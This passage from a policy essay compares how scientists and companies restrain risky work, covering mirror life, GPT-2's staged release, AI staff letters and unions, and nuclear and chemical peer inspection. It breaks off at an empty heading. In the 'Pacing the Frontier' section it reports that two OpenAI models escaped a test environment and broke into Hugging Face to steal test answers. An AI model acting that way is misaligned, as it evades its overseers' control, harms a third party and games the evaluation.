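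The authors tried to leave useful research alone. Slides from the National Academies say they started from the position that work on mirror molecules for medicines and attempts to build ordinary cells from scratch should continue, but that nobody should make mirror bacteria. Common Dreams quotes them as opposing even mirror bacteria "with engineered biocontainment measures". The Asilomar conference had recommended containing dangerous bacteria, so the later group was asking for considerably more restraint.

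Support has grown since then. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Several American funders have ruled out funding it, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

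By February 2026, no major scientific body had declared a moratorium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Ireland he was disappointed because a rule against research that leads directly to mirror life seemed "a simple ask". Later that year, the effort moved further into diplomacy. *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) records a joint statement by an American non-profit and a Chinese arms-control association that nobody should ever create mirror organisms, and a British government commitment to work on the risks. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, is drafting recommendations for governments and scientific institutions.

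Many of the scientists involved do not want to rely on their own restraint for long. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as a medium-term measure. Signatories of the Asilomar appeal argued in Think Global Health that voluntary restraint had to become lasting policy, because restraint alone would not stop a determined bad actor once the technology existed. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe found that many scientists and officials at first thought self-regulation might be enough, then changed their minds when her colleagues took them through plausible scenarios. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for the areas of biology that the government considers most dangerous. Legislators could also limit the length of mirror DNA that companies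 may sell.

### Where to draw the line before mirror life

People who want to stop mirror life disagree about which steps toward it to forbid. Most of the argument concerns the mirror ribosome. A ribosome assembles a cell's proteins, and a working mirror version would make mirror molecules much easier to produce. The WHO (2026) notes that some scientists consider it a red line. Others want it for manufacturing drugs. Fady would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept one that was never put into a cell.

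Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company that works on mirror proteins, says in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that regulators should not draw the line just before disaster, because even a small breach would then be dangerous. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research* says that development runs along a continuum from single molecules to whole organisms, so policymakers should discuss stopping points now. UN science advisers want a global forum to define the red lines, according to the United Nations University.

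Some scientists doubt that mirror life is dangerous. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points to animal studies in which short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses. He also argues that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that other researchers think it unwise to call for a moratorium so long before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or harmful. Fady's centre is offering grants to study some of these questions through experiments that don't require making anything close to a bacterium.

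Nobody seems to have broken the agreement so far, but nobody could have made a mirror bacterium anyway. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that this will become possible in ten to thirty years. Researchers also give up little by complying, because most of the commercial value lies in mirror molecules, which they may still make. The agreement will face a real test if somebody finds a profitable use for a mirror cell, or if a mirror ribosome makes building one feasible for many laboratories.

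### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI tried something closer to the physicists' secrecy. It announced GPT-2 but published only a version about a twelfth of its size, fearing that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI hoped this *staged release* would give others time to study misuse and prepare for it.

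Shevlane argues in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that staged release depends on coordination, and OpenAI had arranged very little of it before releasing GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the model and would publish his version. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, partly because he wanted to encourage a habit of caution. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own full-sized version, using about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. Other researchers built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and argued that people needed such a generator to detect its output.

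OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused. But the model may simply have been harmless, so this is weak evidence about whether staged release would work for a dangerous one. The episode does show that withholding a model that students can afford to copy delays its spread by only a few months, unless the developer persuades each student separately not to release a copy.

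### Shevlane's interviews

Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021 to find out how concern about risk could become part of the way they shared their work. He found minor successes but slow progress overall, and concluded that the existing scientific field was an insecure basis for new rules.

Holding back AI research is difficult partly because researchers build the things they study, so publishing a trained model gives everyone a working system. Scientists customarily treat the model as evidence that others need to check the result. Shevlane writes that AI systems travel the world with "diplomatic immunity", because people judge them by scientific standards before they consider the hazards.

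Publishing also helps researchers advance their careers. Employers ask for papers at the leading conferences, and company laboratories sometimes consider them when deciding promotions. A researcher who withholds work may lose credit for it and look like a poor scientist. Szilárd recognized this problem in 1940 and proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing. Breit's scheme at least promised physicists credit later. AI conferences had no similar way to reward researchers who withheld their work.

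In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's most prestigious conferences, tried to work within this system by requiring authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, including possible harms. Shevlane describes the attempt as teaching an old dog new tricks. One problem he identifies is the distance between research and its applications. A team that makes image recognition slightly faster, for example, has little idea whether its method will help doctors read scans or help police track protesters. Authors also have an incentive to avoid controversial topics, because reviewers read the statement when deciding whether to accept the paper.

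The conference's main power was to reject a paper, which would have denied the paper prestige but seldom kept anything secret. Authors often post their papers online around the time they submit them, and NeurIPS tolerates this. Breit, by contrast, could stop a physics paper because physicists normally reached their readers through journals.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Authors must indicate, among many other things, whether they have discussed negative effects on society, and they may answer no if they explain why. They still have to think about the question, at least briefly, but they don't have to hold anything back.

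### Withholding for safety or for profit

Leading companies now keep far more secret than they did in 2019, though not mainly because researchers persuaded them to. When OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, it let customers use the model through an online interface instead of downloading it. This let the company cut off people who misused the model and charge for access. In 2023 it withheld nearly all technical details of GPT-4, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Its chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever, told a reporter that competition was the more important reason.

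Weart distinguishes two kinds of secrecy. Scientists had long held back results until they were ready to publish, so that nobody could use a hint to beat them to the next discovery. Szilárd wanted them to hold back results even when this brought them no advantage. The two kinds can look identical from outside, and Szilárd seems to have confused them when he read a telegram about Joliot's "secret" experiments.

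One way to tell secrecy for safety from secrecy for profit is to ask who decides what to withhold and who still gets access. Breit's committee included people from several institutions, and it circulated sensitive papers to other physicists who needed them. An AI company that withheld a method for safety could show it to outside experts, explain what evidence would justify publishing it, and share any safety findings with competitors. A company protecting its profits would have little reason to do these things. Secrecy does not limit the company's own use of a model, however, and it makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find.

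Developers often have mixed motives for holding back their work. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, probably the clearest successor to staged release, gives defenders a head start in fixing security flaws, and it may also win Anthropic customers. But the field has no shared rule about when to delay a release. Each company decides for itself, and other developers continue to publish open-weight models.

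### When restraint holds

| Episode | Who could do the work | Money and materials | The line | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission, 1939 | A few laboratories in several countries | University and institute funds; strong radioactive sources | Publishing results on chain reactions | One team refused and the plan collapsed |
| Fission, 1940 | American laboratories | University funds, then government contracts | Publishing papers that a committee judged sensitive | Held through the war |
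| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small number of laboratories | Mostly public grants | Two named kinds of experiment | Held for seven months, until graded rules replaced it |
| Embryo editing, 2015 | Many laboratories working with fertility clinics | Fairly cheap; private money sufficed | Starting a pregnancy | He Jiankui broke it in 2018 |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Companies, universities and some students | About $50,000 of computing | Publishing the full model | Others copied it in six months |
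| Mirror life, 2024 | Nobody yet | Costly; public and charitable grants | Making a living mirror cell | No known attempt since |

Six cases are too few to separate these conditions, and the rarest and most secret breaches would not appear in the table. Still, having few laboratories was not enough to ensure restraint. In March 1939 only two groups were running the decisive experiment on neutrons, and one of them, Joliot's team, refused to withhold its results. Joliot's team expected to lose money and credit by waiting, whereas the biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 expected to resume soon.

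Public funding helped because funders could make a voluntary promise binding. NIH could withdraw a grant, and funders who refuse to pay for mirror life can probably delay it by years. It also helped when the restriction was clear. Everyone could tell whether a laboratory had put a tumour virus's genes into bacteria, but people who agree that mirror life should not be created still disagree about whether to allow work on mirror ribosomes.

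Only a few companies can afford the largest frontier AI models, which makes it easier to agree to hold back research. Conditions are otherwise poor because the money is mostly private, a company that waits could lose its market, and models improve gradually, with no obvious last step before the dangerous one. The mirror-life agreement has nevertheless inspired a proposal for a conditional pledge by AI company staff.

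In an early argument on an internet forum, a writer urged AI researchers to adopt a norm of frowning upon groups that massively scale up their systems, by adding computing power, data and money, with little regard for safety. Colleagues could discourage newcomers from joining such a group, stop collaborating with it, and withhold the practical know-how that people pick up by working together. The writer thought that a norm would be harder to evade than a law. If a law limited the number of parameters in a model, for example, developers might regain some of the lost performance by storing each parameter more precisely, but other researchers would notice this workaround.

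The obvious objection is that careful groups would slow down while reckless ones carried on. The writer replied that laboratories depend on one another's discoveries, so a slowdown at one would delay the rest. This reply was more convincing when the leading laboratories published their methods. They now learn less from one another because of commercial secrecy, and a company with enough money can hire people with the know-how that its critics refuse to share.

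"Massive" is also a poor threshold, because a model that seems enormous one year may be ordinary three years later. A number would be clearer. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers who cross that threshold take on extra duties, but they may still build the model.

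## Refusal, dissent and pledges by AI company staff

The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 mostly chose their own research. Researchers at a frontier AI company work on what its managers decide to build, so they can't pause much of it unless they have some power over their employer.

### Where staff power comes from

A venture capitalist with more than a decade of AI investments argued in Brookings' *Researchers United?* that AI researchers may have more influence over AI than their chief executives do, because they are hard to replace. One AI technologist had told the investor that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number had since grown, but standout researchers could still earn $5 million a year or more, and a company that lost several at once would struggle to find others.

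Employees also know things that outsiders don't, such as which tests a team skipped, and they can threaten to leave together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign unless he returned, and he was back within five days. They risked little, because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Altman's return is probably the clearest victory that staff at a frontier company have won, but employees who have power won't necessarily use it to make their company more careful. In this case they used it against a nonprofit board whose duty was to OpenAI's mission and not to its investors.

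The investor concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release. Training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and executives control that money. Executives can also replace people who resign, and may need fewer replacements as AI does more of the research.

### Objecting in private and in public

The easiest way for an employee to object is to tell a manager. William Saunders and his colleagues got a draft safety policy changed at OpenAI this way. Managers can act on a private objection without embarrassment, but they can also ignore it without anyone outside the company finding out.

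An open letter makes staff objections harder to ignore, at some risk to the people who sign. In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Google gave up the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

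Google dropped that promise in February 2025. The Next Web reports that Google also fired the leaders of the AI ethics team it had built after the protest. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal, but this time Google went ahead. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a company spokeswoman as saying Google still believed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

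The Maven protest won a promise that stayed on Google's website for more than six years. But the promise was only a company policy, so Google could withdraw it without asking the staff who had fought for it. They might have kept more if they had won a right in their employment contracts, such as a right to refuse military work.

Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. They also had fewer alternative employers, because OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all signed similar deals. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

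### What the signatories of Pacing the Frontier wanted

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier companies addressed a public letter to the US government instead of their employers. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed by AI company staff, warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control. It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatories the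 day after the letter's release and reproduced estimates by the AI researcher Andrew Trask of the share of staff who had signed.

| Company | Signatories | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn data is self-reported. The totals also presumably include salespeople and lawyers, so the share among researchers may have been much higher. Many senior people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

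Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so their employees risked much less by signing than Google's staff had by opposing the Pentagon deal. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

The signatories wanted a government's help because they thought competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who said the companies wanted a neutral party to verify any slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. Researchers can agree that a slowdown may become necessary, but they have no right to inspect a rival's data centre. This weakens the case for relying on professional norms alone, because more than a thousand of the people who would have to uphold those norms thought they needed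 a government. However, one signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, was glad the letter existed but thought it understated the danger. The letter opens by saying that a dramatically better future is "not guaranteed". Soares replied that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or the end of humanity. He also doubted that better security and oversight would help much once AI was rapidly improving itself. He would have asked for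 the option to stop before automated research got out of control.

Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought, probably correctly, that many signatories would not have signed if the letter had said "stop". The vague wording also makes the number of signatures harder to interpret, since people who want better monitoring and people who want an indefinite ban could both sign.

One reader of his post argued that staff letters work when they put pressure on managers, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and that this one was unlikely to change American policy. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters give them political cover to act. Events since then mostly support the first reader. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that on 12 September Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and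 Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. The next day President Trump said that "negative forces" were raising concerns about things that would not happen, and that the United States had to keep its lead over China.

### Whistleblowing

An employee who knows about a specific danger may have signed a contract that forbids talking about it. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and dropped the practice.

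The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Saunders was one of them, and six others stayed anonymous. The Hill quotes their complaint that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked the companies to do four things:

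1. Stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks.
2. Create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism.
4. Refrain from punishing staff who go public after other channels have failed.

The companies have been slow to meet even the first request. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, revealed that her contract had barred her for life from disparaging the company. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the company was looking to amend such contracts after her campaign.

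California has since given some of these employees legal protection. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies may not punish or gag certain employees who report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a "catastrophic risk". Roughly, this means a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Only a few kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

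SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company.

| Situation | Does SB 53 protect the employee? |
| --- | --- |
| A head of testing tells the attorney general that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to believe the danger is specific and substantial |
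| She tells a newspaper instead | No |
| A product designer reads her findings and reports them to the attorney general | Probably not, since managing such risks is not the designer's job |
| She reports that her company is racing its rivals and will probably cut corners later | Probably not, because the danger is not specific |
| An engineer reports a lawful military contract | No |

Other laws fill some of these gaps. California has long protected employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the government. Under American securities rules, companies may not stop staff from contacting the financial regulator, and OpenAI whistleblowers complained to it in 2024 about the company's agreements. British law protects workers who disclose a danger to health or safety, sometimes even to the press. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. But much of what worries AI researchers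 is legal, and laws against retaliation mostly help after the employer has retaliated. An employee on a work visa may have to leave the country long before a court hears the case.

### Refusing work and stopping it

An employee who refuses a task stays at the company but risks dismissal. Chinmayi Sharma would protect such refusals with a licence, and staff at Google DeepMind's London office want a union contract that does so.

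In spring 2026, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union voted by 98% to seek recognition from Google. The rest of the office was not part of the vote. The union members want Google to end its work with the US and Israeli militaries, restore its promise about weapons, set up an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that in May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered to meet through a public mediation service.

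The talks did not satisfy the staff. On 12 November two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes about union recognition, to order a ballot. Bot Mutiny puts the number of eligible employees at about 1,000, while Steinhorn puts it at 1,200. No ballot had taken place by the start of December.

Winning recognition would not give the union a veto over military contracts. According to Steinhorn, management argues that employees may negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law mostly supports Google here, because a union recognised this way can normally force an employer to bargain over only pay, hours and holidays. Talks on anything else would need Google's agreement. The individual right to refuse may be the most realistic of the ethical demands, since Google could grant it without cancelling a contract. If enough employees used it,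 managers would struggle to staff the project.

The union also plans "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini. Liguori thinks companies could not withstand a strike because their AI systems need constant maintenance, though she doesn't think one is close. Stoppages have worked at Google before. In November 2018 about 20,000 employees walked out for part of a day over its handling of sexual harassment, and within a week the company stopped forcing harassment complaints into private arbitration. Google could make that change at little cost to its business, but delaying a frontier model would be expensive.

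American researchers have also discussed forming a union. An online proposal describes a researcher who joins a company because of its safety promises and plans to quit if the company breaks them. When it does, the researcher stays, realising that one resignation won't change anything. A union could threaten a strike by all its members. But American law only requires employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, which probably don't include the decision to train a more powerful model. The law also excludes supervisors from its protections, which may rule out some people leading research teams, and it lets employers permanently replace most strikers.

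Supporters reply that a union contract could help indirectly. It could forbid dismissal without just cause, let shares keep vesting during a strike, and protect employees who depend on the company for a visa. Staff still couldn't negotiate over the model itself, but they would have less to lose by objecting to it.

### Leaving

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before he would have received any shares. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan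 Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right.

Coxon's sacrifice made him more credible. People often suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products sound powerful, but he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He did still own shares in OpenAI. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, though he had been there for only four months. He feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. His warning is therefore a well-informed insider's prediction, not evidence that Anthropic had broken its rules.

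An employee who resigns also loses influence within the company, which no longer has to persuade them of anything. If the most worried researchers leave one at a time, those who remain will be less likely to object.

### Why people wait for one another

Many employees might take a risk if enough colleagues took it too. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's *threshold* as the number of others who must act before that person will join in. He showed that a tiny change in one person's threshold can greatly change how the whole group behaves.

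Suppose ten researchers are considering a walkout, and each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must leave before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9. The researcher with threshold 0 leaves first, which prompts the one with threshold 1 to leave, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have left.

Now suppose the researcher with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead. The first researcher leaves as before, but everyone else will leave only after at least two others have, so nobody follows. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the walkout has shrunk from ten people to one. A manager would probably conclude that the remaining staff were content, even though all nine would have left if enough colleagues had gone first.

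A *conditional pledge*, which takes effect only once enough others have made it, can solve this problem. Each researcher promises to walk out if at least ten sign. Once the tenth researcher signs, each can expect nine others to leave, which meets even the highest threshold.

A pledge that took effect at only three signatures would also work, because three researchers have thresholds of 2 or less and could all sign it. Once they left, the researcher with threshold 3 would follow, then the one with threshold 4, and so on. In general, a pledge that needs *k* signatures can start a walkout if at least *k* people have thresholds of *k* − 1 or less. A pledge that needed two signatures would fail in this group, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

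The example assumes that people know their own thresholds and trust one another to keep the pledge. A pledge also can't help if most of the staff would stay whatever their colleagues did.

### The proposed pledge

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal partly inspired by the mirror-life agreement, applies this idea to AI companies. Each researcher would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier company made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal leaves both numbers open until a survey finds out what researchers would accept. The suggested companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

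The pledge's website would publish the signers' names once every company had reached *N*. Until then, it would show only how many people had signed at each company, without identifying the companies. A researcher could therefore sign without becoming a target, and could see when the walkout was getting close.

Requiring *N* people from every company reassures signatories that no rival will keep working at full strength, but it also lets the staff of one company block the plan. If *N* were 100, *Pacing the Frontier* would have enough signatories at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But Mowshowitz noted that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing from that list. *Pacing the Frontier* was also much easier to sign than a promise to stop work.

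Researchers in China would face further obstacles. They have fewer precedents for this kind of collective action, and the government might impose punishments worse than losing a job. One question in the proposal is whether the pledge would be worthwhile without them. Leaving them out would make the pledge easier to trigger, but some Western researchers might then refuse to sign for fear of helping Chinese companies catch up.

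Visa rules make it harder for some AI researchers in the United States to walk out. About two thirds of the country's top AI researchers studied elsewhere, mostly in China and India, though some have since become citizens or permanent residents. Somebody on an H-1B work visa who loses a job has 60 days to find another sponsor. A non-profit could offer to sponsor people who walked out, since many non-profits are exempt from the annual limit on these visas, but it would need to have real work for perhaps dozens of researchers to do at once.

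The website would also have to check, without alerting the employer, that each signatory worked at a frontier company. According to the proposal, no way of verifying a work email address is free of risk. Encryption could help with part of this by keeping signatories' names locked, much as Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, keeps each report locked until several people have named the same attacker.

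According to the proposal, the public count would be stronger evidence of researchers' concern than an open letter, even if the walkout never happened, because signatories would be agreeing to a personal sacrifice. That is true only if they expect to have to make it. Someone who is sure that xAI's staff will never sign can make the promise and look brave at no risk. The count would be better evidence if the pledge covered fewer companies and had a realistic chance of taking effect.

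Nobody knows how much a walkout would slow AI development. One reader of the proposal suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a company could continue without many of its staff. The proposer replied that companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that a walkout might not be able to have a major effect for much longer.

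## Peer inspection and outside audits of companies

Employees can put pressure only on their own employer, and they seldom know what its rivals are doing. Companies in the same field can learn more about one another if they agree to it. In a *peer inspection*, experts from several organisations examine another organisation's practices. In an *external audit*, an outside body examines a company and reports whether it meets a standard. American nuclear power companies, which have probably had the most success with peer inspection, began it after an accident that they might have prevented by talking to one another.

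### How nuclear operators inspect one another

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread what was happening, and about half of the reactor core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators noticed in time, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the staff at Three Mile Island. President Carter's commission told the industry to set its own safety standards and check that plants met them. By December 1979 the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a commercial reactor joined.

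INPO inspects each plant about once every two years. A team of roughly twenty people, some on loan from other companies' plants, studies the records and watches the operators handle simulated emergencies. It then spends about two weeks on site. Team members stand in the control room, follow maintenance crews and write down what they see. They go over these observations with the plant's managers, who can correct any errors in them, and then look for the underlying problems. The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive, who has to respond with a plan. The next team checks whether the plant carried it out.

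The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, sets the legal minimum. INPO's inspectors also look for places where a plant falls short of the best practice INPO has found anywhere. The engineers on loan take good ideas back to their own plants.

Each plant gets a rating from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but reveals them at a private annual meeting to the chief executives of all its members, who know exactly what a poor rating means. People across the industry told the political scientist Joseph Rees, who interviewed them for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), that the room became tense as each company's ratings appeared on a screen.

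A poor rating also costs an operator money. The operators insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own together, which considers INPO ratings when it sets premiums. It also requires its members to belong to INPO. Because the NRC requires operators to carry this kind of insurance, a company could not easily leave INPO and keep its reactors running.

INPO cannot fine anyone or close a plant, so its influence depends partly on the regulator, the NRC, which can do both. People in the industry described the NRC to Rees as a gorilla in the closet. Rees recounts that INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, while its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, did little. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's pressure worked only after the shutdown, when INPO's president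 sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management. The company's chief executive and its president soon left.

The NRC relies on INPO too. Congress told the NRC to regulate the training of plant workers, but the NRC preferred to leave this to INPO's accreditation scheme. A federal court ruled in 1990 that this was not enough, so the NRC made training mandatory in 1993. Operators can still satisfy the rule through INPO's scheme.

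The drawback of this system is its secrecy. Managers speak more openly to inspectors who won't publish what they hear, but people who live near a plant cannot find out its rating. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's reports from a campaign group, because INPO had provided them voluntarily and might stop if they were released.

### Did the plants become safer?

American reactors improved a great deal in INPO's first two decades, according to figures from the Energy Information Administration, the NRC and the industry.

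| Indicator | 1980 | 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity generated, as a share of the maximum possible | 56% | 88% |
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns of a typical reactor, per year of operation | About 7 | Fewer than 1 |
| Workers' combined radiation dose, per reactor | About 790 person-rem | About 120 person-rem |

The comparison somewhat overstates INPO's effect, because 1980 was an unusually bad year. The NRC had ordered many changes after the accident, which kept reactors idle and exposed the workers who made them to extra radiation. In 1978, reactors had generated about 65% of their maximum output, and the average dose had been around 500 person-rem. Output had only recovered to 66% by 1990, so much of the improvement came more than ten years after INPO began its work.

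Operators also had reasons to improve besides INPO. The NRC tightened its own rules, and in the late 1990s some states began to let power companies compete, which made every idle day expensive. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not get worse when reactors passed to owners who sold electricity on the open market, and that some measures improved. Since every operator belonged to INPO, nobody can compare members with non-members. Rees's interviews are good evidence that INPO changed how managers behaved, but they don't show how much of the improvement INPO caused.

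The system has also missed serious damage. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the cooling water. The acid had been leaking for years, during which both INPO's teams and the NRC's inspectors had visited the plant.

### Hostages of each other

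Rees took his title from the way executives explained their interest in other companies' plants. After Three Mile Island, they believed that the public and the regulator would not distinguish between good and bad operators. A second serious accident anywhere might close every reactor in the country, so even the best operator could lose its business through another company's incompetence.

A hypothetical example shows why this motive is so strong. Suppose a repair at one careless plant would cut its yearly chance of a serious accident by one in a thousand, and an accident would cost each of 50 other operators $2 billion. The repair is then worth $2 million a year to each of them and $100 million a year to the group. If it costs $20 million a year, none of them would pay for it alone, but as a group they have a strong reason to make the careless operator do it.

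Congress had strengthened this motive through the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability. Since 1975, the act has required the operators of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. In 1988 Congress raised the maximum contribution to $63 million per reactor for each accident.

### Responsible Care

Chemical companies had a similar shock in December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public came to distrust the whole industry. Canadian producers started a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the American trade association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Member companies promised to follow detailed codes on matters such as pollution, emergency planning and the safe transport of chemicals.

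For roughly its first decade, the American programme had almost none of INPO's oversight mechanisms. Companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, which did not require outside checks or expel companies that fell behind.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US government's register of toxic emissions to compare each plant's releases with those of plants of similar size and type, and followed about 1,500 companies for several years. The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their competitors already. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry finds it hard to regulate itself without explicit penalties, because a careless company can join for its reputation and change very little.

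Results from later studies were more mixed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared members' plants with similar ones outside the programme between 1988 and 2001. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that membership raised toxic air pollution by about 16%. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two thirds.

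Both results could be right, because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and draws press attention to every other one, whereas a slow leak of solvent mostly harms the neighbours. Similarly, network operators who joined the voluntary scheme for routing security took the steps that protected themselves and neglected the one that protected others. The American association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s, which suggests that it no longer thought companies' own reports were enough.

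### Auditors before and after Enron

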